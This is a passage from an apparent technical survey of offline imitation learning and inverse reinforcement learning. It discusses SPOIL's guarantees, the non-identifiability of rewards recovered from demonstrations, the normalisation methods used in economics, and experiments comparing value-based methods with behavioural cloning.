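Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens then. According to Moulin and colleagues, they proved that finding the policy in the class whose trajectories are closest to the expert's in Hellinger distance is computationally intractable in the offline setting. They also found an efficient algorithm with a weaker guarantee. On top of the usual sampling error, its imitation gap can include a term of order

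$$H\,\log W\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_{\mathrm H}^2(\pi,\pi_E),$$

where $D_{\mathrm H}^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' trajectories. $W$ is the largest ratio between the expert's probability for an action and the probability that any policy in the class gives it. If the expert takes an action half the time and some policy in the class gives it a probability of 0.5%, $W$ is at least 100. If some policy rules the action out, $W$ is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

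Foster and colleagues also give a bound for this case. Its extra term does not grow with $H$ or $W$, but it measures the mismatch by the chi-squared divergence, which Moulin and colleagues think is often far too large to be useful. They also point out that language models learn well from human text, even though no reasonable policy class is likely to contain the policies of the people who wrote it. Worst-case results about misspecified classes may therefore be too pessimistic for such tasks.

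An example by Moulin and colleagues shows how misleading these bounds can be. It has one state and five actions, with features −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the reward is proportional to the feature. The expert takes each of the two extreme actions about 47% of the time. The learner uses a linear softmax policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\theta\varphi(a)}$, where $\varphi(a)$ is the action's feature. Such a policy can favour either end of the range but not both. It gets closest to the expert by giving all five actions equal probability, and the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies is then about 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 2.

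With enough data, cloning learns equal probabilities in this example. The average feature under equal probabilities is zero, as it is under the expert, so the two policies earn the same return. The cloned policy therefore has no imitation gap, although Moulin and colleagues present the example as a negative result for cloning. The existing bounds are loose here.

### SPOIL: assumptions about values instead of the expert

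Moulin and colleagues replace the assumption about the expert's policy with one about the environment. Their method, Saddle-Point Offline Imitation Learning (SPOIL), comes with what they believe are the first guarantees for learning Q-functions directly from expert data. It uses the same comparison of actions as AdVIL:

$$\mathcal L(\pi;Q)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_E}\Big[Q(s,a)-\sum_b\pi(b\mid s)\,Q(s,b)\Big].$$

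As with AdVIL, the largest value of $\mathcal L$ over a class $\mathcal Q$ bounds the imitation gap, here up to a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, provided that the class contains $Q^\pi$, the learner's own Q-function under the true reward. SPOIL therefore looks for a solution to

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\;\mathcal L(\pi;Q).$$

It starts from a policy $\pi_1$ that gives all actions equal probability and repeats two updates for $K$ rounds. The critic chooses the Q-function that makes the current policy look worst on the demonstrations:

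$$Q_k\in\arg\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(Q(s_i,a_i)-\sum_b\pi_k(b\mid s_i)\,Q(s_i,b)\Big).$$

The policy then shifts probability towards the actions with high values under that function, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q_k(s,a)}.$$

Finally, SPOIL returns the policy from a randomly chosen round. The proof bounds the average gap over all rounds, which equals the expected gap of the returned policy. The bound has two parts. One is the average score $\mathcal L(\pi_k;Q_k)$, which the small policy steps keep low even though the critic responds to each step. The other is the error from estimating $\mathcal L$ with a finite number of demonstrations.

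Since the policies change during training, $\mathcal Q$ must contain the Q-function of every policy. Moulin and colleagues call this $Q^\pi$-realizability. The expert, however, can be arbitrarily complex and may even base its decisions on the whole history.

In the linear version, every Q-function is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. If $\epsilon$ is the permitted gap in normalised return, which is the return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, the number of expert state-action pairs needed is of the order of

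$$\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\epsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. For general classes, it is of the order of

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal A|\;\log\mathcal N(\mathcal Q)}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^4},$$

where $\mathcal N(\mathcal Q)$ is the covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to a given accuracy. Both rates assume that the pairs are independent draws from the expert's occupancy measure.

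With ten features, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the linear formula gives 100,000 pairs, and halving the error takes four times as many. With two actions and a log covering number of 10, the general formula gives about 700 million pairs, and halving the error takes 16 times as many. The general case is harder because each policy depends on the sum of all earlier critics. A sum of linear functions is still linear and needs only $d$ weights, whereas a sum of general functions becomes more complex with every round. Moulin and colleagues do not know whether the general case's dependence on the fourth power of $1/\epsilon$ is necessary.

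For the total return $J$, the powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ rise to four and eight, so these guarantees are weak for long tasks. But they do not depend on the number of states or the complexity of the expert.

### Why SPOIL does not contradict the lower bound

The lower-bound environment shows what the assumption adds. Take a discounted version of it in which the good action in a state is the same at every step. A wrong action has a value of zero under any policy. A good action earns 1 and then leads to a fresh draw, so its value is the same in every ordinary state. Every Q-function in this environment is therefore a multiple of a single feature:

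$$\varphi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }a\text{ is the good action in }s,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A learner given this feature meets SPOIL's assumption with $d=1$. From a single demonstrated decision, it can infer that the expert prefers actions with a feature of 1 and apply this in every state, including those missing from the data. But the feature already marks the expert's action in every state, and the lower bound concerns learners without this information.

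Without such a feature, the learner could use a table with one feature per state-action pair, which can represent any Q-function. But then $d=|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$, and the learner can no longer generalize from a demonstration in one state to other states. With 50 states, two actions and $1/(1-\gamma)=100$, SPOIL's bound on the gap after 50,000 samples is still larger than the highest possible return, so the bound guarantees nothing.

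Moulin and colleagues doubted that SPOIL's assumption could be relaxed to cover only the expert's Q-function, and the later negative result of Viano and colleagues supported their doubt.

Cloning can use the same features. With a linear softmax policy, which takes action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\varphi(s,a)}$, the gradient of the average log-likelihood is

$$\hat g(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\varphi(s_i,a_i)-\sum_b\pi(b\mid s_i)\,\varphi(s_i,b)\Big).$$

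The linear version of SPOIL computes exactly this vector. For a critic with weights $w$, the score of the policy on the demonstrations is $w\cdot\hat g(\pi)$. At the maximum of the likelihood, $\hat g(\pi)$ is zero, so no linear critic can find a difference between the cloned policy and the expert on the data. (If the features can predict every recorded action perfectly, the likelihood has no finite maximum, but $\hat g(\pi)$ approaches zero as the weights grow.)

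This holds even if no linear softmax policy matches the expert. If every Q-function is linear in the features, the only remaining error in the return comes from the finite sample. SPOIL's policies are also linear softmax policies, so its bound on this error carries over to cloning with bounded weights. In the linear case, the advantage therefore comes from knowing good features, and a cloning learner with the same features shares it. The argument does not extend directly to general classes, where the critics need not correspond to the parameters of a policy.

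Moulin and colleagues instead compare SPOIL with cloning in a policy class large enough to contain the expert. They regard the two as complementary, with SPOIL suited to complex experts in simple environments and cloning to simple experts in complex environments. They leave open whether an analysis of cloning could make better use of the environment's structure.

### A critic that tests the policy

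SPOIL's critic does not estimate how much return an action will bring. Suppose there is one state with two actions, $a$ and $b$, and the expert takes $a$ 70% of the time. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and let $\mathcal Q$ contain every function with values between −10 and 10. If the learner takes $a$ half the time, the critic assigns 10 to $a$ and −10 to $b$, because the expert takes $a$ more often. With a step size of 0.05, the learner's next probability of taking $a$ is 73%, which is more than the expert's 70%, so the critic swaps the two values.

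The value of $a$ has dropped by 20 points although nothing in the environment has changed. The two actions may even be equally good. The critic's output indicates only the direction in which the policy differs from the expert. With a smaller step size of 0.005, the policy eventually stays between 69% and 71%, while the critic keeps switching between the same two extremes.

Even with a smaller class $\mathcal Q$, the critic selects the function that maximizes the difference. The proof requires only that $\mathcal Q$ contain the true $Q^\pi$, not that the selected function be close to it. A good guarantee for the policy is therefore no reason to trust the critic's values for planning or scoring.

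### The disagreement with IQ-Learn

Without the entropy bonus and the reward penalty, IQ-Learn's objective is identical to $\mathcal L$, but IQ-Learn solves it in the opposite order. It finds the policy that minimises the objective for each Q-function, then searches for the best Q-function. Besides the lack of smoothness mentioned earlier, Moulin and colleagues object that they see no clear way to bound the imitation gap using the resulting function of $Q$.

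Both problems are easiest to see by writing out the minimisation. Without entropy, the minimising policy always takes the action with the highest value, which leaves

$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_E}\Big[Q(s,a)-\max_b Q(s,b)\Big].$$

This expression is never positive, and it reaches its maximum of zero if $Q$ is zero everywhere. That solution is optimal but favours no action, so a change of 0.001 in one value can switch the policy to another action. SPOIL's order avoids this problem because SPOIL searches for a policy with a low worst-case score, and that score directly limits the policy's imitation gap.

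With the entropy bonus, the expression becomes the smooth cloning log-likelihood again, so the criticism does not show that the regularised method performs badly. For example, the guarantee for cloning also covers the regularised method in the tabular case with a deterministic expert.

SPOIL's guarantee depends on finding the best critic in every round. The best critic has a simple formula for linear functions, but finding it may be intractable for a neural network. In their neural-network experiments, Moulin and colleagues took a single gradient step instead of maximising exactly, so their theorem does not cover the version they tested there. AdVIL has the same objective but takes simultaneous gradient steps for the policy and the critic, and Moulin and colleagues think equivalent guarantees are unlikely to hold for a critic trained this way.

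## What does a reward recovered offline tell us?

SPOIL returns only a policy, and its critic's values mean little on their own. But some users of inverse methods want the reward itself. A hospital may want to know what its clinicians are trying to achieve, or a designer may want to use the reward to train a new policy after the environment changes. A learner can recover the right policy but the wrong reward, even if it knows the environment completely, because many rewards are consistent with the same policy. A learner with only demonstrations also lacks the transitions needed to compute rewards for actions the expert did not take.

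### Many rewards for one policy

Suppose for now that the learner knows all transition probabilities and the expert's exact policy $\pi$, and that $\pi$ is the softmax policy of some soft Q-function. Since $Q(s,a)=V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the Bellman equation gives the reward as

$$R(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V(s')\big].$$

The policy determines only the first term. $V$ can be any bounded function of the state, and $\pi$ is the optimal soft policy for the reward that each choice gives. Adding $c(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$ to a reward, for some function $c$ of the state, is called potential shaping. With 50 states and two actions, a reward has 100 entries. The policy has only 50 independent numbers, one probability per state, which leaves 50 degrees of freedom in the reward.

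The simplest choice is $V=0$, which makes the reward $\log\pi$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that behavioural cloning therefore already solves the inverse problem if any reward that explains the behaviour is acceptable.

A small example, loosely modelled on a 1987 study by the economist John Rust, shows how different these rewards can be. A manager inspects bus engines, which are either new or worn. At the next inspection, a bus has a worn engine if the manager kept the old one and a new engine if the manager replaced it. The manager replaces 10% of new engines and 50% of worn ones, and the discount factor is 0.9. Both rewards in the table explain these choices exactly.

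| Engine | Action | Manager's probability | Reward if $V=0$ | Reward if replacing earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | keep | 90% | −0.11 | 3.65 |
| New | replace | 10% | −2.30 | 0 |
| Worn | keep | 50% | −0.69 | 1.45 |
| Worn | replace | 50% | −0.69 | 0 |

### When the choice of reward matters

Either reward works for some purposes, such as comparing policies. By the telescoping identity, potential shaping adds $c(s_0)$ to the return of every policy that starts in $s_0$, so the differences between their returns stay the same. If the engine is new at the start, a policy that replaces only worn engines earns 2.51 more than one that never replaces any under both rewards, excluding the entropy bonus. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* concludes that $\log\pi$ is enough for comparing policies as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay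 the same. The comparison still requires knowing which states each policy leads to.

Changing the transitions breaks this equivalence. Suppose half of the supplier's replacement engines are now worn. If replacing earns 0, the best policy is to keep worn engines, which gives a return of 14.5 from a worn engine, compared with 11.3 for replacing it. If the reward is $\log\pi$, the best policy is to replace worn engines, which gives a return of −5.1, compared with −6.9 for keeping them. The shaping term contains the old transition probabilities, so it no longer cancels under the new ones. The manager's past choices cannot show which policy is better.

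### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists have studied this problem as dynamic discrete choice. In their models, a person who takes action $a$ in state $s$ receives $r(s,a)$ plus a random amount $\varepsilon(a)$. The person sees this amount before choosing, but the researcher never sees it. The manager, for example, might have heard an odd noise from an engine that looks fine in the records. If the random amounts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with a longer tail to the right, the choice probabilities are exactly those of a softmax policy. The equations and the inferred rewards are then the same as in entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning.

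Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, attribute the main difference between economics and inverse reinforcement learning to their goals. Economists want to predict what people would do under different conditions, for example if a company sent its customers a coupon, and this requires the exact reward. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually accept any reward compatible with the data.

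In 1993, Hotz and Miller showed that choice probabilities reveal differences in value between actions. For a softmax policy,

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}.$$

To get from these differences to a single reward, economists add a normalisation. They typically pick an anchor action $a_0$, such as doing nothing, and assume that its reward $g(s)$ is known in every state. Applying the formula for $R$ to the anchor gives

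$$V(s)=g(s)-\log\pi(a_0\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a_0)}\big[V(s')\big].$$

This is a Bellman equation with exactly one bounded solution, so no free function of the state remains. In the bus example, the anchor is replacement, with $g=0$. The value of a new engine satisfies $V=2.30+0.9V$, so $V=23.03$. The value of a worn engine is $0.69+0.9\times23.03=21.42$. The reward for keeping a new engine is then $-0.11+23.03-0.9\times21.42=3.65$, as in the table.

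Setting the anchor's reward to zero causes problems only if its true reward varies between states. If a replacement really costs 5 whatever the engine's condition, all four recovered rewards are 5 too high, which doesn't affect any comparison between policies, even under new transitions. If replacing a new engine costs less because the company can resell the engine it removes, the normalisation distorts the other rewards.

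The scale of the reward also has to be assumed. If the unobserved amounts are twice as large as the researcher assumed, the true rewards are also twice as large, and the choices look the same. The ranking of policies stays the same, but the researcher can't convert the rewards into units such as dollars without further information.

### Cloning followed by regression

Rust's original method solved the whole decision problem again for each candidate reward, which becomes impractical with many states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proposes a simpler procedure, Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward (GenPQR). It also allows a broader normalisation, in which a weighted average of the rewards in each state is known:

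$$\sum_a m(a\mid s)\,R(s,a)=g(s).$$

The weights $m$ form a policy. Putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor normalisation. In medicine, $m$ could be standard care, with $g$ estimated from historical outcomes.

GenPQR first trains a classifier to predict the expert's actions, which gives an estimate of $\log\pi$. This is behavioural cloning. It then solves

$$G(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_{a'}m(a'\mid s')\,G(s',a')\Big]$$

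for an auxiliary function $G$. This is the ordinary Q-function of the policy $m$ under the reward $\log\pi-g$, so existing methods for evaluating a policy from logged data can estimate it. One option is repeated regression with bootstrapped targets. The reward follows directly:

$$R(s,a)=G(s,a)-\sum_b m(b\mid s)\,G(s,b)+g(s).$$

None of these steps requires an explicit model of the transitions, but the method depends on which transitions the data contain. The theory assumes that the expert takes every action with positive probability in almost every sampled state, and that the recorded actions lead to states that the data also cover. The error bound also requires the data to cover the actions that $m$ takes and the states it would visit in the long run. The bound grows with the largest ratio of an action's probability under $m$ to its probability under the expert. If the expert takes the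 anchor action at least 10% of the time, this ratio is at most 10.

A sufficiently random expert can provide all of this in the strict setting, but a deterministic one cannot, because $\log\pi$ is minus infinity for every action the expert never takes. An implementation can set a lower limit on the estimated probabilities, but the limit then determines the answer. A limit of 1% gives the untaken actions a log-probability of −4.6, and 0.01% gives −9.2. Rare actions are a problem even if every action has some probability. Under typical assumptions, lowering the smallest probability from 10% to 0.1% makes the part of the bound that comes from estimating the policy ten times larger.

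Recovering rewards precisely is hard even when the normalisation is correct. The experiments used a synthetic environment in which one action, the anchor, had a true reward of zero. With 2,500 trajectories and the anchor chosen in a quarter of decisions, the correlation between recovered and true rewards on separate test states was 0.73. With 200 trajectories and a rarer anchor, it was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns part of its solution from the anchor's transitions alone.

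### What a normalisation cannot supply

A normalisation does not replace missing transitions. Suppose the bus company's records stop whenever the manager keeps a worn engine. The decision is on file, but the next state, $x$, is not. Replacing an engine still earns 0 in every state and still leads to a new engine, so the values of new and worn engines remain 23.03 and 21.42. The reward for keeping a worn engine is now

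$$R(\text{worn},\text{keep})=-0.69+21.42-0.9\,V(x),\qquad V(x)=-\log\pi(\text{replace}\mid x)+0.9\times23.03.$$

The reward is about +2.07 if the manager would always replace the engine in $x$, and about −2.07 if the manager would replace it only 1% of the time. Both values satisfy the normalisation and fit every recorded decision, but the positive value makes keeping a worn engine better in the short run than replacing it, while the negative one makes it worse.

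The implied rewards in the earlier two-action environment, −2.6 and +87.4, differed for the same reason. The expert there was deterministic, so the records did not even contain a frequency for the other action.

### Sets of compatible rewards

A learner can describe all the rewards that the data allow instead of choosing one. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) does this for a deterministic expert, fixed-length episodes and ordinary returns without an entropy bonus. Its feasible set contains every reward under which no policy has a higher expected return than the expert's. Unlike an earlier definition, this one does not require the expert to be optimal in states it never reaches.

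The feasible set depends on where every action leads. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the data cover only part of the environment, no amount of data is enough to learn the set. They therefore bound it from both sides. Let $\mathcal R_{P'}$ be the feasible set if the transition probabilities were $P'$, and let $\mathcal C$ contain every $P'$ that agrees with the true probabilities on the state-action pairs that the data cover. The two bounds are

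$$\mathcal R^{\cap}=\bigcap_{P'\in\mathcal C}\mathcal R_{P'},\qquad \mathcal R^{\cup}=\bigcup_{P'\in\mathcal C}\mathcal R_{P'}.$$

Whatever the unseen transitions are, a reward in $\mathcal R^{\cap}$ is compatible with the expert and a reward outside $\mathcal R^{\cup}$ is not. The data do not determine whether the rewards in between are compatible, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter bounds are learnable. Their algorithm, PIRLO, estimates both sets from finite data. To allow for sampling error, it shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer one, so that with high probability the true feasible set lies between them. Designers can use PIRLO to check a reward produced by another method, as Lazzati and colleagues demonstrate on highway driving data.

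PIRLO takes a second dataset, from a policy that may explore more than the expert does. In a section titled "A Bitter Lesson", Lazzati and colleagues explain what happens without such exploration. If all the data come from a deterministic expert, every reward in $\mathcal R^{\cap}$ satisfies

$$r(s,\pi_E(s))\ge r(s,a)\quad\text{for every action }a\text{ and every state }s\text{ the expert visits.}$$

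The data do not show where action $a$ leads, so it might lead to the same next states as the expert's action. The two actions would then differ only in their immediate rewards, and the expert would be optimal only if the expert's action had a reward at least as high as that of $a$.

This rules out any reward under which the expert gives up immediate reward for a later benefit. Suppose a manager always replaces worn engines, at a cost of 3 today, because a new engine earns 1 more per day for the next ten days. The true reward is then lower today for replacing a worn engine than for keeping it. That reward lies outside $\mathcal R^{\cap}$ because the data include no worn engine that was kept, and such an engine might have been as good as new the next day. A reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others is always compatible, but it only restates the policy. Lazzati and colleagues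 conclude that the restriction brings inverse reinforcement learning closer to behavioural cloning and its limitations.

Knowing the next-state distribution of even one other action relaxes the restriction. If that distribution differs from that of the expert's action, $\mathcal R^{\cap}$ contains rewards that give the other action a higher immediate reward than the expert's.

Even with good coverage, the feasible set of rewards is hard to estimate in large environments. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that no method can estimate it efficiently when there are very many states, even if the environment has a linear structure. It proposes a different way to describe which rewards fit the expert.

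### IQ-Learn's correlation of 0.99

These limits seem hard to reconcile with a well-known result for IQ-Learn. Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between recovered and true rewards on Hopper, a task in which a simulated one-legged robot must hop forwards, compared with 0.90 for GAIL. They conclude that their method is suitable for inverse reinforcement learning. On other tasks, IQ-Learn's correlations ranged from 0.67 for the Atari game Pong to 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart.

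The Hopper reward probably came from the learner's own transitions as well as ten expert demonstrations. Garg and colleagues trained on Hopper with access to the environment, and IQ-Learn uses both kinds of data in that setting. Their offline experiments covered only three simpler control tasks, so the Hopper result is weak evidence about rewards learned from demonstrations alone.

The figure also compares total rewards per episode rather than rewards for single decisions. Totals can correlate just because some episodes last longer than others, even if the learned reward does not distinguish between actions. Suppose three episodes last 100, 500 and 1,000 steps, and the true reward is 3 per step. A learned reward of 0.5 for every action in every state gives totals of 50, 250 and 500, which correlate perfectly with the true totals of 300, 1,500 and 3,000. Episode length matters on Hopper because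 the robot earns a bonus for each step it stays upright and the episode ends when it falls. IQ-Learn's reward is surely more informative than a constant, but the correlation does not show by how much.

Garg and colleagues do not specify which policies produced the episodes they compared. The correlation of 0.99 depends only on the states in those episodes, so the recovered reward could be completely wrong in other states without lowering it.

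Strictly offline training could give a very different result. As shown earlier, a table of Q-values can fit some demonstrations with an implied reward of zero at every recorded pair, which leaves the correlation with the true reward undefined. Kang and colleagues consider fitting estimates to the Bellman equation necessary for recovering the exact reward, and they list IQ-Learn among the methods that do not do this.

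EconIRL's *Simulation Study*, part of a software library's documentation, tests IQ-Learn in synthetic environments with known rewards. In the main test, the learned policy imitated the expert well and remained close to optimal after the testers changed the environment, but the recovered rewards, values and Q-function all failed the accuracy checks. According to the documentation, the policy did well because it happened to suit those particular changes. In a separate test, the data covered only one of three states and one of six state-action pairs, but every measure except coverage passed. The library now rejects such results for lack of coverage.

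### Uses for a recovered reward

Garg and colleagues warn that their recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so the rewards don't transfer directly to a new environment. A suitable normalisation can remove this dependence where the data cover the relevant actions, but the designers must still find a good policy for the new environment. Kang and colleagues suggest labelling the recorded transitions with the recovered rewards and running offline reinforcement learning on them. This makes sense if only the reward changes, for example because of a coupon. If the transitions change, the old records show the wrong next states. In either case, the learner again faces extrapolation errors.

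When a recovered reward is used to explain behaviour, a perfect fit is no evidence that the expert was pursuing that reward. In the entropy-regularised model, any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for some reward, including the policy of an expert who acts out of habit or misunderstands the task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also distinguishes the reward that the model implies from the one that drives the person.

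Improving on the expert also depends on this distinction. In the bus example, the manager replaces half of the worn engines. Under the normalised reward, the best fixed rule is to replace all worn engines and keep all new ones. If the manager is simply inconsistent, this rule raises the expected return from a new engine from 17.6 to 19.2. But in the discrete choice model, the manager's choices vary because details missing from the records, such as an odd noise, give one action a real advantage. If we count these advantages, which average zero for each action, the manager already earns 23.0, and the fixed rule would reduce this to 19.2. The recorded choices are identical in both cases, so the designers have to find out why the manager's decisions vary before they can call the rule an improvement.

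## Do reward and Q-function methods beat cloning in experiments?

A learned policy can perform well even if the reward or Q-function behind it is wrong, so the limits on recovering rewards don't determine how well these methods imitate. In the papers that introduced them, ValueDICE, energy-based distribution matching (EDM), IQ-Learn and SPOIL all did better than behavioural cloning when learning from demonstrations alone. But most of ValueDICE's lead disappeared when Li and colleagues added a standard regulariser to the cloning baseline.

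### The first claims: ValueDICE and EDM

Kostrikov and colleagues tested ValueDICE offline in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on tasks where jointed robots learn to run, walk or hop. With a single expert trajectory, ValueDICE beat cloning on many of these tasks. Li and colleagues later reproduced this result with five random seeds.

EDM's first test used four simpler environments with discrete actions. The last two columns of the table give average returns.

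| Task | State | Actions | Random policy | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 4 numbers | 2 | 19 | 500 |
| Acrobot: swing a jointed arm up to a given height | 6 numbers | 3 | −440 | −87 |
| LunarLander: land a rocket | 8 numbers | 4 | −452 | 272 |
| BeamRider: an Atari shooting game | colour image | 9 | 955 | 1,624 |

Jarrett and colleagues trained each method on 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 trajectories and ran the resulting policy for 300 episodes. They repeated this 50 times, with ten sets of demonstrations and five network initialisations for each set. They rescaled the returns so that a random policy scored 0 and the demonstrator scored 1. A return of 0 on LunarLander, for instance, becomes a score of about 0.62.

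On all four tasks, EDM matched or beat cloning, deep successor features, ValueDICE and the reward-regularised classifier of Piot and colleagues. Its advantage was largest with few demonstrations. ValueDICE and deep successor features were less consistent than the methods designed for fixed data. ValueDICE was built for continuous actions, so the researchers had to replace its output layer for these tasks.

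The comparison between EDM and cloning is relatively well controlled, because both used the same network and differed only in EDM's extra state term. But EDM's loss ignores next states, so its advantage cannot come from information about the states that actions lead to. The state term might work mainly as a regulariser, which would also explain why it helped most when data were scarce.

### Hospital records

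The other test of EDM used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Jarrett and colleagues selected 5,833 patients who had received antibiotics, mechanical ventilation or both. The state contained 28 vital signs and laboratory values from the previous two days, and the learner predicted the doctor's choice for each day. One version covered only whether the patient was ventilated, while the other had four options: ventilation, antibiotics, both or neither.

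The table gives the accuracy for four treatments and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for both versions. The AUC measures how well a method's scores separate the cases in which doctors chose a treatment from those in which they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Method | AUC, ventilation only | Accuracy, four treatments | AUC, four treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.500 | 25.1% | 0.500 |
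| Deep successor features | 0.906 | 68.2% | 0.857 |
| Cloning | 0.914 | 69.6% | 0.859 |
| Reward-regularised classification | 0.911 | 70.1% | 0.864 |
| ValueDICE | 0.915 | 70.7% | 0.864 |
| EDM | 0.922 | 72.0% | 0.873 |

In the four-treatment version, EDM agreed with the doctors on about 24 more decisions per thousand than cloning did. If the two methods' errors are independent, this difference is about 2.6 standard errors. For the ventilation-only AUC, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, which is weaker evidence.

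Comparing cloning with reward-regularised classification is a better test of whether using next states helps. The classifier's penalty uses the next state to compute implied rewards, much as IQ-Learn's offline loss does. The penalty made little difference on these records. It raised the four-treatment accuracy by half a percentage point, within the margin of error, and slightly lowered the ventilation-only AUC.

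The true reward is unknown, so Jarrett and colleagues could only compare the predicted treatments with doctors' actual choices for held-out patients, which are what cloning is designed to predict. These figures therefore don't measure whether patients would have done better. EDM's higher score means that it predicted doctors' decisions somewhat better in states that doctors had encountered, but not that it would handle the consequences of its own mistakes better.

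### IQ-Learn on three control tasks

Garg and colleagues compared IQ-Learn offline with cloning, EDM, AVRIL and ValueDICE on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander. They used the same numbers of trajectories and evaluation episodes as the EDM study, with ten seeds, but trained their own experts. IQ-Learn clearly outperformed the other methods on all three tasks. With one trajectory, it matched the expert on Acrobot and came close on CartPole.

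IQ-Learn's better-known results on MuJoCo and Atari come from training with access to the environment.

Thinning left very little data in each trajectory in these experiments. If an expert balances the pole for 500 steps and only every 20th is kept, the learner gets 25 state-action pairs. As explained earlier, a table of values could make IQ-Learn's penalty zero on such thinned data without changing the policy, so any benefit from the penalty must come from how a neural network shares weights between states.

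The settings of the experiment make the penalty weaker still. Garg and colleagues used an entropy coefficient of 0.01, which usually means that the entropy bonus is multiplied by $T=0.01$. The softmax policy is then proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/T}$, and $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ equals $T\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Writing $Q=Tq$ and $V=Tv$ and dividing the offline loss by $T$ gives

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\frac{T}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\Big[\big(q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]\big)^2\Big].$$

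For the same $\alpha$, the penalty now has a hundredth of the weight it has with $T=1$. In the earlier example of a single repeating state, the expert took one action 90% of the time, and the learner took it about 78% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.5. With a weight of 0.005, the learner would take it 89.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as with cloning.

IQ-Learn thus probably minimised a loss close to the cloning loss, so its large lead over cloning is surprising. Training may explain some of the lead. Because the network's output is divided by 0.01, a change of 0.01 in a Q-value changes the corresponding logit by 1, and the policy can respond much faster to each update. Cloning may also have overfitted, since Garg and colleagues trained every method until convergence and do not mention weight decay in their description of the offline set-up.

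Such details mattered in another of their offline experiments, where they trained IQ-Learn on a single LunarLander trajectory with three formulas for the same Kullback–Leibler divergence. Two formulas led to similar returns, and the third did noticeably worse. Since the formulas are equivalent, the difference must come from how easy they are to optimise with a network and a finite dataset.

### Cloning with weight decay

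Li and colleagues re-examined ValueDICE, starting with the cloning baseline. Kostrikov and colleagues had used a cloned policy that learned both an average action and the spread around it, because ValueDICE also learns a stochastic policy. Li and colleagues found that performance suffered when the two outputs shared hidden layers. They instead trained a network to output a single action by minimising the squared difference from the expert's action.

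This simpler baseline still fell behind ValueDICE until they added the weight decay described earlier. ValueDICE's standard implementation already included orthogonal regularisation, with a coefficient of 0.0001. The original comparison therefore varied both the objective and the regularisation.

| Method | Without the regulariser | With the regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | good at first, then deteriorates | nearly matches the expert (weight decay) |
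| ValueDICE | poor | nearly matches the expert (orthogonal regularisation) |

The table shows that ValueDICE's objective was not needed for good performance on these tasks. The earlier finding that ValueDICE could beat unregularised cloning even with a discount factor of zero supports this conclusion. The table does not show that the two methods' objectives are interchangeable, because the methods used different regularisers.

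Implementation can also affect the cloning baseline in the other direction. In their MuJoCo experiments, Garg and colleagues included a cloned policy from a standard software library, trained on ten trajectories. The table shows its average returns. Cloning trains without using the environment, so these results are offline, unlike the IQ-Learn scores published next to them.

| Task | Cloning | Expert | Share of expert's return |
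|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,345 | 3,533 | 38% |
| Half-Cheetah | 2,701 | 5,098 | 53% |
| Walker | 3,730 | 5,274 | 71% |
| Ant | 2,272 | 4,700 | 48% |
| Humanoid | 2,057 | 5,313 | 39% |

Li and colleagues used one trajectory to nearly match the expert on the same kind of tasks. The experts, networks and training procedures all differed between the two studies, so we can't attribute the gap to weight decay alone. But a new method could appear to improve greatly on one of these baselines and be no better than the other.

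### Why these tasks are easy for cloning

Cloning can match an expert on the MuJoCo tasks after a single demonstration. Li and colleagues suggest this is because transitions are almost deterministic and every episode starts from nearly the same position. A cloned policy can then retrace the recorded path.

The theorem behind this explanation applies to a finite set of states, in which the learner can return to exactly the same state. In a continuous environment, the robot starts slightly to one side of the recorded path, and the outcome depends on whether this deviation grows. A deviation that shrinks by 10% per step soon becomes negligible, while one that grows by 5% per step is more than 130 times as large after 100 steps. Deterministic transitions do not prevent this growth, because it depends on the robot's mechanics and on how the policy responds to small deviations.

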